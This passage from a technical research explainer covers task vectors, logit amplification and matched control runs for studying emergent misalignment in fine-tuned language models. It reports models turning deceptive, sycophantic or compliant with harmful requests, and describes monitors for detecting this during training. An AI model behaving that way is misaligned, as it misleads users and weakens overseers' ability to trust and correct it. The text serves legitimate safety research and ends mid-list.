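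These results come from one fine-tune of each kind. The harmful run was only ten steps long, so scaling its vector to the common length may have moved the model much further than training did. The specificity could also be to compliance rather than to harm.

### Past the fine-tuned model

Extrapolating beyond α = 1 is not guaranteed to work, but the results can be surprisingly good. In *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) took twelve open models that had gone through preference training. For each model, they calculated how that training had changed the weights and added another 10% to 50% of the change to the trained weights, so α was between 1.1 and 1.5. They chose the amount using a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer.

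All twelve models improved on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers. After a correction for GPT-4's bias toward long answers, the gains ranged from 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points. In a separate experiment, a model trained on 20% of the preference data rose from 12.9% to 21.3%, while a model trained on all of the data scored 17.3%.

Zheng and colleagues explain the gains with a first-order approximation. A small step beyond the fine-tuned weights helps if the model's match with human preferences was still improving along τ when training stopped. If training had reached the best point on the line, extrapolation would bring no gain, even if τ represented only human preferences. So a gain is evidence that τ represents human preferences, but the absence of a gain is only weak evidence against this.

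The same experiments show that the vectors also made answers longer, so "human preference" does not fully describe them. One 20-billion-parameter model gained 10.1 points before the correction for length and only 2.4 after it. In the training data, preferred answers averaged 319 tokens and rejected ones 277, and extrapolation amplified this difference too. For a model trained on 40% of the data, even a small step past α = 1 made answers much longer, and the reward soon stopped rising.

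Extrapolating from a worse model through a better one doesn't always produce a further improvement. Extrapolating from a pretrained Mistral model through its instruction-tuned version made the answers worse. It also failed with two releases of Google's Gemma chat model, the second of which may not have been trained from the first.

### Amplifying outputs instead of weights

Researchers can also extrapolate the model's predictions and leave its weights alone. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Aranguri and McGrath do this with the logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next token. Both models read the same text, and the next token comes from

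logits_start + α(logits_fine-tuned − logits_start)

with α above 1. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, of which 5% was bad, then asked it an unrelated question about a marriage. About 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful. At α = 1.3 it was 1 in 30. Such a small increase in α can have a large effect because the shift applies to every token and adds up over an answer.

Early in a training run, the method can also reveal behaviours that the full run will produce. One model never complied with a harmful request in 50,000 samples, either before a round of reinforcement learning or 5% of the way through it. After the full run, it complied once in 100 samples. When the change from the first 5% was amplified about twentyfold, it complied once in 25. The amplified rates are higher than the real ones, so Aranguri and McGrath recommend the method for finding behaviours, not for estimating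 how common they are. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) also amplifies logit differences, to search fine-tuned models for planted behaviours.

Reichherzer and colleagues do estimate how common a behaviour is. They reverse the logit change from safety fine-tuning until failures are frequent, then extrapolate back to the real models. In the secret-token example, they moved 4.5 times as far from the original model as fine-tuning had, in the opposite direction, and 124 of 1,024 answers failed. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct measurement. The extrapolation works because the logarithm of the failure rate changes roughly linearly with distance while failures are fairly rare. The line bends as failures become common, just as the rate in the log-odds example levels off near 100%.

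Logit amplification is also a useful comparison for weight curves. It changes the log-odds between any two tokens after the same text linearly with α. Like the weight path, it gives the starting model's predictions at α = 0 and the fine-tuned model's at α = 1. If the harmful rate jumps at the same α on both paths, the jump probably comes from converting log-odds into rates. If it jumps only on the weight path, the network's nonlinear response to the weight change is the likelier cause.

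### Choosing the controls

A harm curve needs control curves for comparison. The usual minimum is one norm-matched random vector, but one is not enough. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of steering vectors for sycophancy, uses ten random vectors at the same coefficient as the vector under test and reports their mean and spread. If that vector were no different from a random one, it would still beat all ten about one time in eleven, so the gap between its effect and the random mean, relative to the spread, is more informative than its rank.

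Matching the length may still leave the control too weak, since a random vector as short as a typical task vector barely changes the model. An alternative is to match how much each edit changes the output. Reichherzer and colleagues measure this by the KL divergence, which is the average, over answers Y from the edited model, of

ln P_edited(Y) − ln P_start(Y)

KL divergence is zero if the edit changes no probabilities, and estimating it requires no human or automatic judge. They found that α = 1 produced different amounts of change in different fine-tunes, but that failure rates for six fine-tunes of one model fell roughly on the same curve when plotted against KL divergence. A team could scale up a random vector until it produces the same KL divergence as the harm vector, then compare the rates of harmful responses. The random vector may damage the model before reaching that divergence,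 but the coherence curve would show this.

Vectors from benign fine-tunes are a harder test than random ones, and the best of them comes from a matched control run. Whichever control the team uses, it should search over α in the same way for the control as for the harm vector. If it tries nine coefficients for the harm vector and reports the best result, but tries only one for the control, the harm vector has an unfair advantage.

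Finally, the harmful run and the benign run each need several seeds, and each seed needs its own curve, because averaging can change the curve's shape. If three harmful runs jump from refusal to compliance at α = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, their average rises in three smaller steps and looks like a gradual response, even though each model changes abruptly.

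## What the training dataset adds to the vector

A harm vector also contains whatever else the model learned from its training texts, such as their subject, length, tone and layout. Matched control runs help separate these from the harm.

### A vector with known parts

Suppose that a team fine-tunes a chat model on harmful chemistry answers, and that the vector is

τ = c + t + f

where c comes from the harm, t from the topic and f from the format. Suppose also that the three parts are perpendicular, with lengths 1, 3 and 4. The length of τ is then √(1 + 9 + 16) = 5.10, and its cosine with c is 1/5.10, or 0.20. The team calls τ the harm vector, but harm accounts for only 1/26 of its squared length.

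A model fine-tuned on harmless answers to the same chemistry questions has the vector t + f. A second pair of runs uses finance questions, and its topic part has the same length as the first pair's but is perpendicular to it.

| Vectors compared | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Harmful chemistry and harm itself | 0.20 |
| Harmful chemistry and benign chemistry | 0.98 |
| Harmful chemistry and harmful finance | 0.65 |
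| Benign chemistry and benign finance | 0.64 |

A team that had only the two harmful runs might take the cosine similarity of 0.65 between them as evidence of a shared harm direction. Only 0.04 of it comes from harm, and 0.62 comes from the format. The two benign runs are almost as similar to each other.

Subtracting the benign chemistry vector from the harmful one leaves exactly c. This method, called contrastive subtraction, works in the example because each vector is the sum of its parts and both contain the same t and f.

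Real runs also contain noise from the random seed and the order of the data. Suppose each run adds an independent noise vector of length 1. Subtracting one run from the other still cancels the topic and format, but not the noise. The difference between two perpendicular noise vectors of this length is √2, or 1.41, long, which is longer than the harm part. The result has a cosine of 0.58 with c, compared with 0.19 before the subtraction. Averaging the differences from ten independent pairs of runs would shrink the noise to 0.45 and raise the cosine to 0.91.

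Seed noise is often much larger than this. The two clip-art fine-tunes described earlier had a cosine of only about 0.36 with each other. For two harmful chemistry runs to be that dissimilar, each would need noise of length 6.8. Subtracting the twin would then slightly lower the cosine with c, from 0.12 to 0.10, because the noise it added would be larger than the topic and format components it removed. In this example, subtracting a single twin raises the cosine with c only if two harmful runs with different seeds have a cosine above about 0.5. The LoRA runs with different seeds mentioned earlier all had cosines below that.

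Removing the topic and format parts may help more with behaviour than these cosines suggest, even when the result looks noisier, because those parts change what the model writes, whereas a short random vector barely changes it. However, some of the apparent noise may be a different way of producing the same behaviour, as in the two-weight network, and that part does affect the model. Giving both runs the same seed is an easy improvement, because it fixes the order of the data and LoRA's random starting matrix, so some of the noise is common to both runs and cancels.

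A twin can also learn the topic and format less strongly than the harmful run does. Harmless answers are often close to what a chat model would have written anyway, so they produce smaller gradients than more surprising text. If the twin moves only 80% as far along t and f, subtracting its vector leaves a fifth of them behind, and this remainder has length 1, the same as the harm part. One remedy is to remove the whole component of τ along the twin's vector, which gives c here whatever the twin's length.

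### Insecure code, written for a class

As Nadaf recounts, Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a set of eight selected questions, and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. In the best-known control, the training answers contained the same vulnerable code, but the user requested it as material for a security course. This change removed most of the effect.

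Both datasets contain the same code, so the code can't explain the difference. The datasets differ in the assistant's apparent intent. In one, the assistant slips vulnerabilities into code for a user who didn't ask for them, and in the other, it includes them because the user wants them.

The choice of control partly decides which concept the difference can represent. If a team subtracted the vector of the educational run from that of the insecure run, the ability to write vulnerable code would largely cancel, and "hidden sabotage" might be a fair name for the rest. If the team instead subtracted the vector of a run on secure code, the result would also contain the habit of writing vulnerable code, and "insecure code" would fit better.

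The educational control isn't perfectly matched, because its prompts mention teaching and the others don't. The difference would include whatever the model learns from requests about courses. A run in which users ask for secure code for a course would show how large that part is.

### Where the first training step points

Nadaf measured how much of the insecure-code effect at the first training step is specific to intent, using the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model described earlier. Adam, a common optimiser, moves every weight by the same amount in the first step, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient, so each dataset defines a direction in weight space.

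To test whether that direction leads towards broad misalignment, Nadaf used prompts unrelated to the training data, each with one misaligned answer and one aligned answer of similar length. Both answers came from the same group of misaligned models, so a change in writing style should not favour either. The gradient of the log-probability margin between the two answers gives the direction that most quickly makes the misaligned answer more likely relative to the aligned one.

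The table gives the average cosine between that gradient and several other directions:

| Direction | Cosine with the misalignment gradient |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.0000029 |
| Complete weight changes of three misaligned models | 0.0028 to 0.0037 |
| First step on insecure code for teaching | about 0.018 |
| First step on secure code | about 0.018 |
| First step on insecure code | 0.0192 |
| First step on harmless chat | 0.0233 |
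| First step on insecure code paired with the wrong requests | 0.0316 |

A random direction is far too easy a baseline for a claim about a dataset's content, because any fine-tune on real text would have a larger cosine with the misalignment gradient. The cosine for insecure code is about 6,600 times as large as the random direction's, but the cosine for harmless chat is about 8,000 times as large, and scrambling the insecure dataset raises its cosine. Every direction from real text has a positive cosine with the gradient, for reasons that Nadaf could not identify.

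The comparison between the two versions of the insecure code did show a small effect of intent, about 7% of the level common to both versions. Some prompts are much easier to move than others, and the cosines for the two versions rise and fall together across prompts, with a correlation of 0.99, so Nadaf compared the versions prompt by prompt. The insecure version pointed further towards misalignment in 69% of the 75 groups of prompts. In a permutation test, the probability of such a result by chance was about 1 in 10,000, the lowest value the test could return.

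The difference between the two versions was still modest after training. By step 375, the margin had risen by an average of 39.5 natural-log units in the insecure runs and 35.0 in the educational runs, which served as the control. The rise in the control was thus nearly nine-tenths as large. A researcher who had trained only on insecure code would probably have attributed the whole rise to that code.

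The complete weight changes in the table come from models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. These models are broadly misaligned, yet their weight changes have a much lower cosine with the misalignment gradient than the change from a single training step on harmless chat. The topics differ, so the comparison is loose. A misaligned model can have a low cosine because the gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the starting weights, and full training makes larger ones. A high cosine with such a gradient is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a vector to cause misalignment.

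### Do the parts add up?

Contrastive subtraction assumes that harm contributes the same thing whatever the topic. Nadaf also ran a relevant experiment with bad advice and code from four domains. Training one model on a mixture of all four raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128.2. A harmless mixture with the same number of tokens and domains raised it by 115.2. Judged behaviour separated the two fine-tuned models far better than this log-probability did, with 26.9% of answers judged misaligned after the bad mixture and 1.0% after the harmless one.

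Nadaf then trained a separate LoRA update on each bad domain and added the four together without further training. If each update contained the same harm part c, the sum would contain 4c and should have a strong effect. Instead, the log-probability rose by 115.6, which is less than three of the four updates each produced alone and about the same as the harmless mixture produced. This is evidence against simple addition, but it isn't conclusive. The measure rises quickly at first and then levels off, so it could fail to show the full size of a stronger effect. The four updates may also have interfered with one another, as updates that change the same weights often do.

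Harm and topic could easily interact. Bad medical advice requires some medical knowledge, and a model may learn to distort that knowledge without learning anything about bad investment advice. In that case, the difference between a harmful run and its twin contains one part for harm in general and another for harm in medicine, and data from a single topic can't separate them.

### Controls that also moved

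A model fine-tuned on benign answers as a control can drift far from the starting model. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked models' activations along seven directions, including those for honesty, power-seeking and sycophancy. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on dangerous answers to questions about extreme sports. The controls were fine-tuned on benign answers that GPT-4o wrote to the same questions. For each of three seeds, both runs used the same 1,000 prompts.

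The benign runs drifted 72% as far as the dangerous ones in the Llama model and 65% as far in the Qwen model. But across all four models, the benign runs produced misaligned answers at most 0.46% of the time, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% for the dangerous runs. The size of an internal change is therefore a poor guide to whether it involves misalignment.

The direction of the change didn't always distinguish harmful training from harmless training. In Llama and Gemma, training on ordinary maths problems and training on bad medical advice moved the activations along nearly the same main axis, each with a cosine of about 0.98. The two kinds of training differed mainly in how far they moved the activations. In Mistral and Qwen, the harmless training also moved them in a somewhat different direction.

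Nghiem and colleagues tested several automatic monitors for detecting misalignment during training. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. A monitor that used only the total size of the LoRA weight change missed 50% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 17% of the safe ones. Using the size of the change in each layer lowered those rates to 17% and 11%, and using all seven activation measurements gave rates of about 2% each. The length of a task vector is therefore a weak indicator of whether the model became misaligned, and the distribution of that length across layers is a better one.

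The same experiments also include "evil numbers", a dataset of number sequences with sinister associations. Its creators designed it to cause emergent misalignment, but it didn't do so in these four models. Naming a vector after this dataset would be misleading, because the name would describe the designers' intention rather than the effect of training.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used matched controls on a larger scale in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets that other researchers had used to cause emergent misalignment. Twelve of these datasets have a control with the same prompts but aligned answers, and each control run used the same training settings and seed as its harmful counterpart. The team tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour and removed test questions on the subject of the training data, so a model trained on bad medical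 advice wasn't asked medical questions. This reduces the influence of the topic, because the remaining questions test for behaviour that spread beyond it.

Their measure is the change in the rate of a behaviour, divided by the most it could have risen. It is 0 for no change, 1 if the model now always misbehaves, and negative if the model improved. These are the averages for four of the behaviours:

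| Behaviour | Harmful runs | Matched controls |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 |
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 |
| Sycophancy | 0.127 | 0.000 |

The controls stayed close to zero on three behaviours, which is good evidence that the answers caused most of the harm there, rather than the prompts or fine-tuning itself. On deception, however, the control shifted by −0.114 and the harmful run by 0.429. If a model deceived in 60% of cases before training, these shifts would lower the rate to 55% and raise it to 77%, respectively. The harmful run would then be 17 percentage points above the starting model and 22 above its control. An ordinary task vector subtracts the starting weights, which corresponds to the first comparison. Contrastive subtraction subtracts the control's weights, which corresponds to the second, so it might give a vector with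 a stronger effect on deception.

Each run used only one seed, so part of the movement in the controls may be due to chance. Domingues and colleagues have the pairs of runs that contrastive subtraction needs, but they measured only behaviour, so their results don't show whether the weight differences share a direction.

These results also suggest that "misalignment" is a poor name for what such datasets teach. Models trained on insecure code and models trained on a misaligned maths dataset gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions that most studies use, but the first group became more discriminatory (a shift of 0.18) and the second more deceptive (a shift of 0.31). Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tunes with identical scores on the standard questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. In Qwen3.8-27B, the rate of misaligned behaviour only rose from 13.5%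 to 13.7%, although training had converged and the LoRA updates were active. A weight difference from that model would therefore contain little or no harm, even though the training data was harmful.

### Fine-tunes with other aims

Developers fine-tune models for thousands of ordinary purposes, and safety often changes as a side effect. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) gave 1,523 dangerous requests in 13 categories to each of 213 public fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B. GPT-5.6 Luna scored every answer from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance, and the researchers compared each fine-tune's average scores with those of its original model.

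In many categories, the fine-tunes were more compliant on average than the models they came from. For Qwen, the increases were relatively large for disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud. Both families became safer on average when asked to infringe copyright. The variation between fine-tunes was often larger than the average shift, so some became much riskier while others improved.

Some of these models have names that suggest everyday aims, such as medical questions, translation or code. Many others come from safety or interpretability research, a few are named after insecure code or poisoned data, and some have names that don't indicate an aim. The survey therefore can't show how much harm an average benign fine-tune does. Still, it suggests that a safety change after fine-tuning should be compared with the change from ordinary fine-tuning rather than with zero. If a harmful run makes a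 model 0.5 points more compliant, and ordinary runs of the same length make it 0.2 points more compliant, only 0.3 points can be due to the harmful content.

If nearly all fine-tuning weakens refusals a little, an ordinary harm vector includes this general weakening, and subtracting the vector from a model fine-tuned for maths may restore some refusals. This may partly explain why Hazra and colleagues' harm vector made maths and code models safer. Contrastive subtraction would remove the general weakening from the vector, because the benign twin has it too. The resulting vector would represent harmful content more faithfully but might be less useful for repairing the maths model.

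### Removing what other vectors share

A team often has no matched control, only a collection of fine-tunes that others have published. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) uses such a collection to split a task vector into a shared part and a unique part.

The analysis treats one weight matrix at a time. The change W to that matrix affects the layer's output only along certain directions, which are the columns of U in the singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ. The projection P = UUᵀ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along those directions. If two task vectors share a direction, their projections P₁ and P₂ both leave it unchanged, so it is an eigenvector of P₁P₂ with eigenvalue 1. A direction that belongs to only one of them has an eigenvalue near 0.

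In practice, directions from different fine-tunes never match exactly, so Damirchi and colleagues count a direction as shared if its eigenvalue is above 0.85. For two vectors, this means their directions are within about 23 degrees of each other. They project W onto the shared directions to get the shared part and subtract that from W to get the unique part.

The method needs updates that change few output directions. A full fine-tune usually changes all of them at least slightly, so projecting onto those directions leaves every vector as it was, and everything would count as shared unless one first dropped the weakest directions. The split also doesn't account for which inputs trigger a change, so two updates count as sharing an output direction even if they write to it in response to quite different text.

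For the toxicity experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on toxic text from ToxiGen, a set of machine-written hate speech and harmless text, and separately on toxic text from RealToxicityPrompts, which comes from the web. They removed the parts that each resulting vector shared with a pool of other Llama 2 fine-tunes, then subtracted the unique part from the original model. In the table, lower toxicity and higher ability are better. Ability is the average accuracy on four tests of reasoning and knowledge, with one figure for each unique vector.

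| Version of Llama 2 7B | ToxiGen toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Plain vector subtracted | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Unique part subtracted | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 and 34.7 |

On ToxiGen, subtracting the plain vector barely reduced toxicity, while subtracting the unique part cut it by more than half. Damirchi and colleagues attribute this to the shared part, which limits how much of the plain vector one can subtract before the model loses other abilities. The ability scores support this explanation, since the unique part removed more toxicity with less loss of ability. On RealToxicityPrompts, though, the plain vector already removed two-thirds of the toxicity, so the shared part can't always be this limiting. Some baseline figures come from an earlier paper, and it is unclear whether the plain and unique results started from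 the same fine-tuned models.

The result shows that the unique part is more specific than the plain vector, but not that it represents toxicity. "Unique" means only that the other fine-tunes in the pool don't share it. The pool included models trained on physics problems, clinical notes, questions about the Roman Empire and several sets of instructions. Hate speech often consists of short statements about ethnic or religious groups, and none of these datasets does, so the unique part may contain the subject and genre of hate speech as well as the hate. In the earlier example, a pool that shared the format but not the topic would leave c + t, whose cosine with harm is only 0.32.

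The pool can also remove too much. It contained the chat version of Llama 2, whose developer trained it to avoid toxic text, and two "uncensored" models. Safety training might move the weights in roughly the opposite directions from toxic training. The projection treats opposite directions the same, because a vector and its negative lie on the same line. Part of the toxicity direction might then be counted as shared and removed from the unique part.

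Damirchi and colleagues got the best balance between low toxicity and preserved ability when the pool included all the models, and the worst when it included only the official chat model and its uncensored variant. Subtraction did less damage to other abilities as the pool grew. This suggests that a larger pool removes more of what fine-tunes have in common, but it doesn't show how large the pool must be before only toxicity is left.

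ToxiGen also contains harmless text, which allows a sharper test. A team could fine-tune on the harmless text with the same recipe, extract the unique part with the same pool, and subtract it from the original model. If this reduced toxicity nearly as much as subtracting the toxic text's unique part, most of that part's effect would come from the genre.

Shared parts can be useful too. Damirchi and colleagues combined vectors from several image-recognition tasks to help with a task that none of them had covered. Across ten such tests, average accuracy was 61.5% with only the shared parts, 58.3% with the plain vectors and 55.3% with only the unique parts. If every fine-tune in a pool were harmful but on a different topic, harm would be in the shared part, and discarding that part would remove it. If only one fine-tune were harmful, harm would be in its unique part instead. A team therefore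 can't use the split to identify a concept unless it knows what the pool has in common.

Matched controls on several topics would show whether the vector represents harm in general or only harm within one topic. A team could train a harmful and a benign run on each of chemistry, finance and sport, with several seeds, and subtract within each topic. This removes most of the effect of topic and format, so the team can then check whether the differences agree across topics. Seed noise will keep the cosines between them low, even if the topics share a concept. The cosine between two differences on the same topic, trained with separate seeds, gives a ceiling for comparison. If same-topic differences have a cosine of 0.30 and cross-topic differences 0.28, nearly everything that is reproducible across seeds is common to all three topics, and "harm" is a reasonable name for it. If the cross-topic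 cosine is 0.02, the models have learned three separate kinds of harm, and no single vector represents them all.

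## What the training objective and recipe add to the vector

A matched control run uses the same training objective as the run of interest, so it can't show what the objective adds to the vector. Most of the harmful fine-tunes described so far used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers. A team could also teach the same behaviour with rewards, or with pairs of better and worse answers. The resulting models may behave alike even though their weights moved in quite different directions.

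### One behaviour, four losses

Suppose a team wants a model to refuse dangerous requests, and has a refusal y⁺ and a harmful answer y⁻ for each request. Let P(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, and let s(y) be the gradient of ln P(y) with respect to the weights, which points in the direction that makes y more likely fastest.

| Objective | Loss | Direction of a gradient step |
|---|---|---|
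| Supervised fine-tuning | −ln P(y⁺) | s(y⁺) |
| Unlearning | −ln P(y⁺) + γ ln P(y⁻) | s(y⁺) − γs(y⁻) |
| DPO | −ln σ(β(m − m₀)) | s(y⁺) − s(y⁻) |
| Reinforcement learning | Minus the average reward r(y) of the model's own answers | Average of (r(y) − r̄)s(y) |

In the DPO row, m is the margin ln P(y⁺) − ln P(y⁻), m₀ is its value before training, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constants β and γ are positive, and r̄ is the average reward. Reinforcement learning often adds a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

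Supervised fine-tuning changes every weight that can make refusals more likely, including weights that only help produce polite English. DPO changes weights that affect the preferred and rejected answers differently, and its steps shrink as the margin between the answers grows. Unlearning's steps don't shrink in this way, so it can keep lowering the probability of the harmful answer until the model no longer writes sensibly.

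For example, let s(y⁺) = g + c and s(y⁻) = g − c, where c is refusal and g is everything the two answers share, such as grammar and chat format. Suppose g and c are perpendicular, with lengths 4 and 1. Supervised fine-tuning moves the weights along g + c, which has a cosine of 0.24 with c. Unlearning with γ = 0.5 moves them along 0.5g + 1.5c, with a cosine of 0.60. DPO moves them along 2c, with a cosine of 1. Reinforcement learning also gives a multiple of c if the model samples one answer of each kind. If it samples no refusals, every answer earns the same reward and the weights don't move.

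The shared part cancels only if the pairs are well matched. In the preference data that Zheng and colleagues used, preferred answers were longer than rejected ones, so c would also represent answer length.

Changing only the loss can rotate a real update just as far. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* compares eight losses on one Qwen model with one seed, so LoRA's random starting matrix can't explain the differences. The DPO update was almost perpendicular to the supervised one. A loss that differed from the supervised loss by a single multiplicative factor produced an update with a cosine of 0.57 to the supervised update. The cosine was about 0.74 for an offline version of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt.

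### What DPO extracts from pairs

*Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) analyses what a preference objective learns from pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts. It models a toxic text's activation as the sum of four parts: common words, toxicity, context and noise. The non-toxic text's activation has the same context part and no toxic part, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels the context. In a simplified one-layer model, the paper shows that DPO's first gradient contains a similar difference.

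Their editing method, ProFS, uses this difference directly. It subtracts the activations of paired texts, removes the direction for common words, and finds the strongest directions in what is left. It then edits the weights of the feed-forward layers to remove those directions from their output. With 500 pairs, ProFS lowered GPT-2 Medium's toxicity score from 48.0 to 26.8, while DPO with 2,000 pairs lowered it to 36.4. ProFS harmed fluency slightly more, raising perplexity from 29.7 to 32.5, while DPO raised it to 29.9.

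The two strongest directions corresponded mostly to swear words. The third corresponded to words such as "disclaimer" and "opinion", and the fourth to words such as "nation" and "empire", so pairing the texts had not removed every difference in topic. The raw difference between toxic and non-toxic text evidently contained much more than toxicity. When Uppaal's team left the common-word direction in the edit, the toxicity score fell to 9.9, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense.

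DPO's first gradients overlapped with the ProFS directions far more than a random matrix did, and the overlap grew with the number of pairs. This supports the theory, but both methods learned from the same kind of pairs, in which a text generator wrote the toxic text and the non-toxic text came from Wikipedia. Both methods could therefore also have picked up the difference in source.

Swapping the labels in half of the pairs barely affected ProFS, whereas DPO was sensitive to wrong labels. ProFS deletes an axis, which is the same whichever end is labelled toxic. A task vector also needs the correct sign, which comes from the labels.

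### Three safety methods on one small model

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning on a small transformer trained on an artificial language. Each prompt combines an operation with something to apply it to, to imitate real requests, in which "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but not with "bomb". Safety training taught the model to answer unsafe prompts with a special null token and to follow the other prompts as usual.

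In the examined layers, the weight change ΔW mostly wrote to output directions that the original weight matrix barely used. It also responded much more strongly to unsafe prompts than to safe ones. The control, further training on ordinary instructions, wrote to those directions much less. But every unsafe prompt had the same one-token answer, so ΔW may represent "produce this token" rather than a broader notion of safety.

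DPO and unlearning separated the activations for safe and unsafe prompts more than supervised fine-tuning did, and the resulting models were harder to jailbreak. They were still far from secure, as one kind of jailbreak succeeded 97% of the time against a DPO model. Successful jailbreaks produced activations similar to those of safe prompts, so ΔW hardly responded to them.

Jain and colleagues also moved the weights in a straight line from the starting model to a safety-tuned one. As the weights moved closer to the safety-tuned model, behaviour on safe prompts stayed much the same, while unsafe prompts became easier to tell apart from safe ones. Safety-tuned models can therefore each have a smooth linear path back to the same starting model and still differ in robustness. These paths don't show whether a similar path connects the DPO and supervised models.

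With α above 1, the supervised model became more robust to jailbreaks and kept its performance on safe prompts. Part of the gap between the methods may therefore come from how far training moved the weights rather than from the direction. A comparison of objectives should include results with the vectors scaled to the same length, or with the best α for each vector.

### Aligned minus base

In the artificial language, Jain and colleagues could subtract the weights from just before safety training. For Llama 2 and Llama 3, they compared the chat model with the pretrained one. That difference has at least two parts:

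θ_chat − θ_pretrained = (θ_instruct − θ_pretrained) + (θ_chat − θ_instruct)

The first bracket contains most of the instruction following, chat format and style mentioned earlier. The second contains safety training, usually mixed with training to be more helpful. If the brackets are perpendicular and have lengths 10 and 1, the whole vector has a cosine of only 0.10 with the second, so it points almost entirely along the first. Yang and colleagues' alignment direction has the same problem.

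The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, does seem to change more. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) examined models whose developers had released the weights from each stage. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged, while later preference training or reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% unchanged. Subtracting the checkpoint just before the last stage therefore avoids much of the confound, but the difference still includes any style that the preference data rewarded.

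### Why some objectives change fewer weights

The kind of text a model trains on explains these percentages better than the name of the objective does. The table shows four of the cases that Mukherjee and colleagues examined:

| Training | Were the answers close to what the model would write? | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on selected answers from the model itself | Yes | 91.2% |
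| Supervised, on other answers | No | 6.8% |
| DPO, after supervised training on similar data | Yes | 81.4% |
| DPO, without that preparation | No | 7.7% |

Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, offer an explanation. For supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and two kinds of distillation, they prove that the average gradient for weight i satisfies

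|gᵢ| ≤ a√Fᵢ

Here Fᵢ measures how sensitive the probabilities of the model's own answers are to that weight. It depends on the model and the prompts, but not on the reward or the example answers. The factor a measures the strength of the training signal. In supervised fine-tuning, it is large when the examples are unlike the model's own answers.

In a small Qwen model just before reinforcement learning on maths, the 1% of weights with the highest Fᵢ included 47% of the 1% with the largest gradients. A harm vector and a maths vector from the same model might therefore change many of the same weights. Mukherjee's team compared two runs with different data, seeds and algorithms, and found that 59% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, against 23% expected by chance. Overlap in which weights change is not evidence that two vectors share a concept.

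Vectors that change the same weights can still point in different directions. For example, the edits (1, 1) and (1, −1) change the same two weights but are perpendicular. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that updates from separately trained reinforcement-learning models for maths were nearly perpendicular in almost every layer. Merging two such models made them worse at maths, while merging two supervised models helped. The models came from separate projects, so differences in data and settings may be partly responsible.

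Rounding also hides many small changes. Models usually store weights in bfloat16, a format that loses any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight, as *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes. With a learning rate of 0.000001, typical of reinforcement learning, the Adam optimiser needs about 80 steps in the same direction to move the weight that far.

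Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, raised the learning rate and found that most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also found that reinforcement learning tends to avoid the weights that matter most in a low-rank approximation of each matrix, whereas supervised fine-tuning targets them. Models trained with DPO followed the reinforcement-learning pattern. When the researchers rotated a layer's internal coordinates without changing what the model computes, the overlap between runs in that layer's changed weights fell to chance, so which weights change depends partly on the coordinates.

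*GRRR* (2026) reports a result that is hard to reconcile with this. It compares how training rotates the weight matrices, and finds a cosine of 0.98 between supervised and reinforcement-learning versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with matched data and computing budgets. Other pairs of models, without this matching, had cosines below 0.15. However, Zhu and colleagues examined what appear to be the same two models and found that supervised training changed 81% of stored weights, while reinforcement learning changed only 32%. The 0.98 cosine is a good reason to match the data before attributing differences to the training objective, but it comes from a single pair of models.

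### When the teacher supplies the misalignment

An objective can also introduce a concept that the training texts don't contain. In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's probabilities. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, made teachers misaligned by fine-tuning them on one kind of bad answer, such as harmful medical advice. They then trained aligned students on harmless prompts in three ways:

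- In supervised fine-tuning, the student copies the teacher's answers, and the loss is −ln P_student(y).
- In off-policy distillation, the student reads the teacher's answers and matches its probabilities for every possible next token. The loss is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities.
- In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher only scores them. The loss is the average of ln P_student(y) − ln P_teacher(y).

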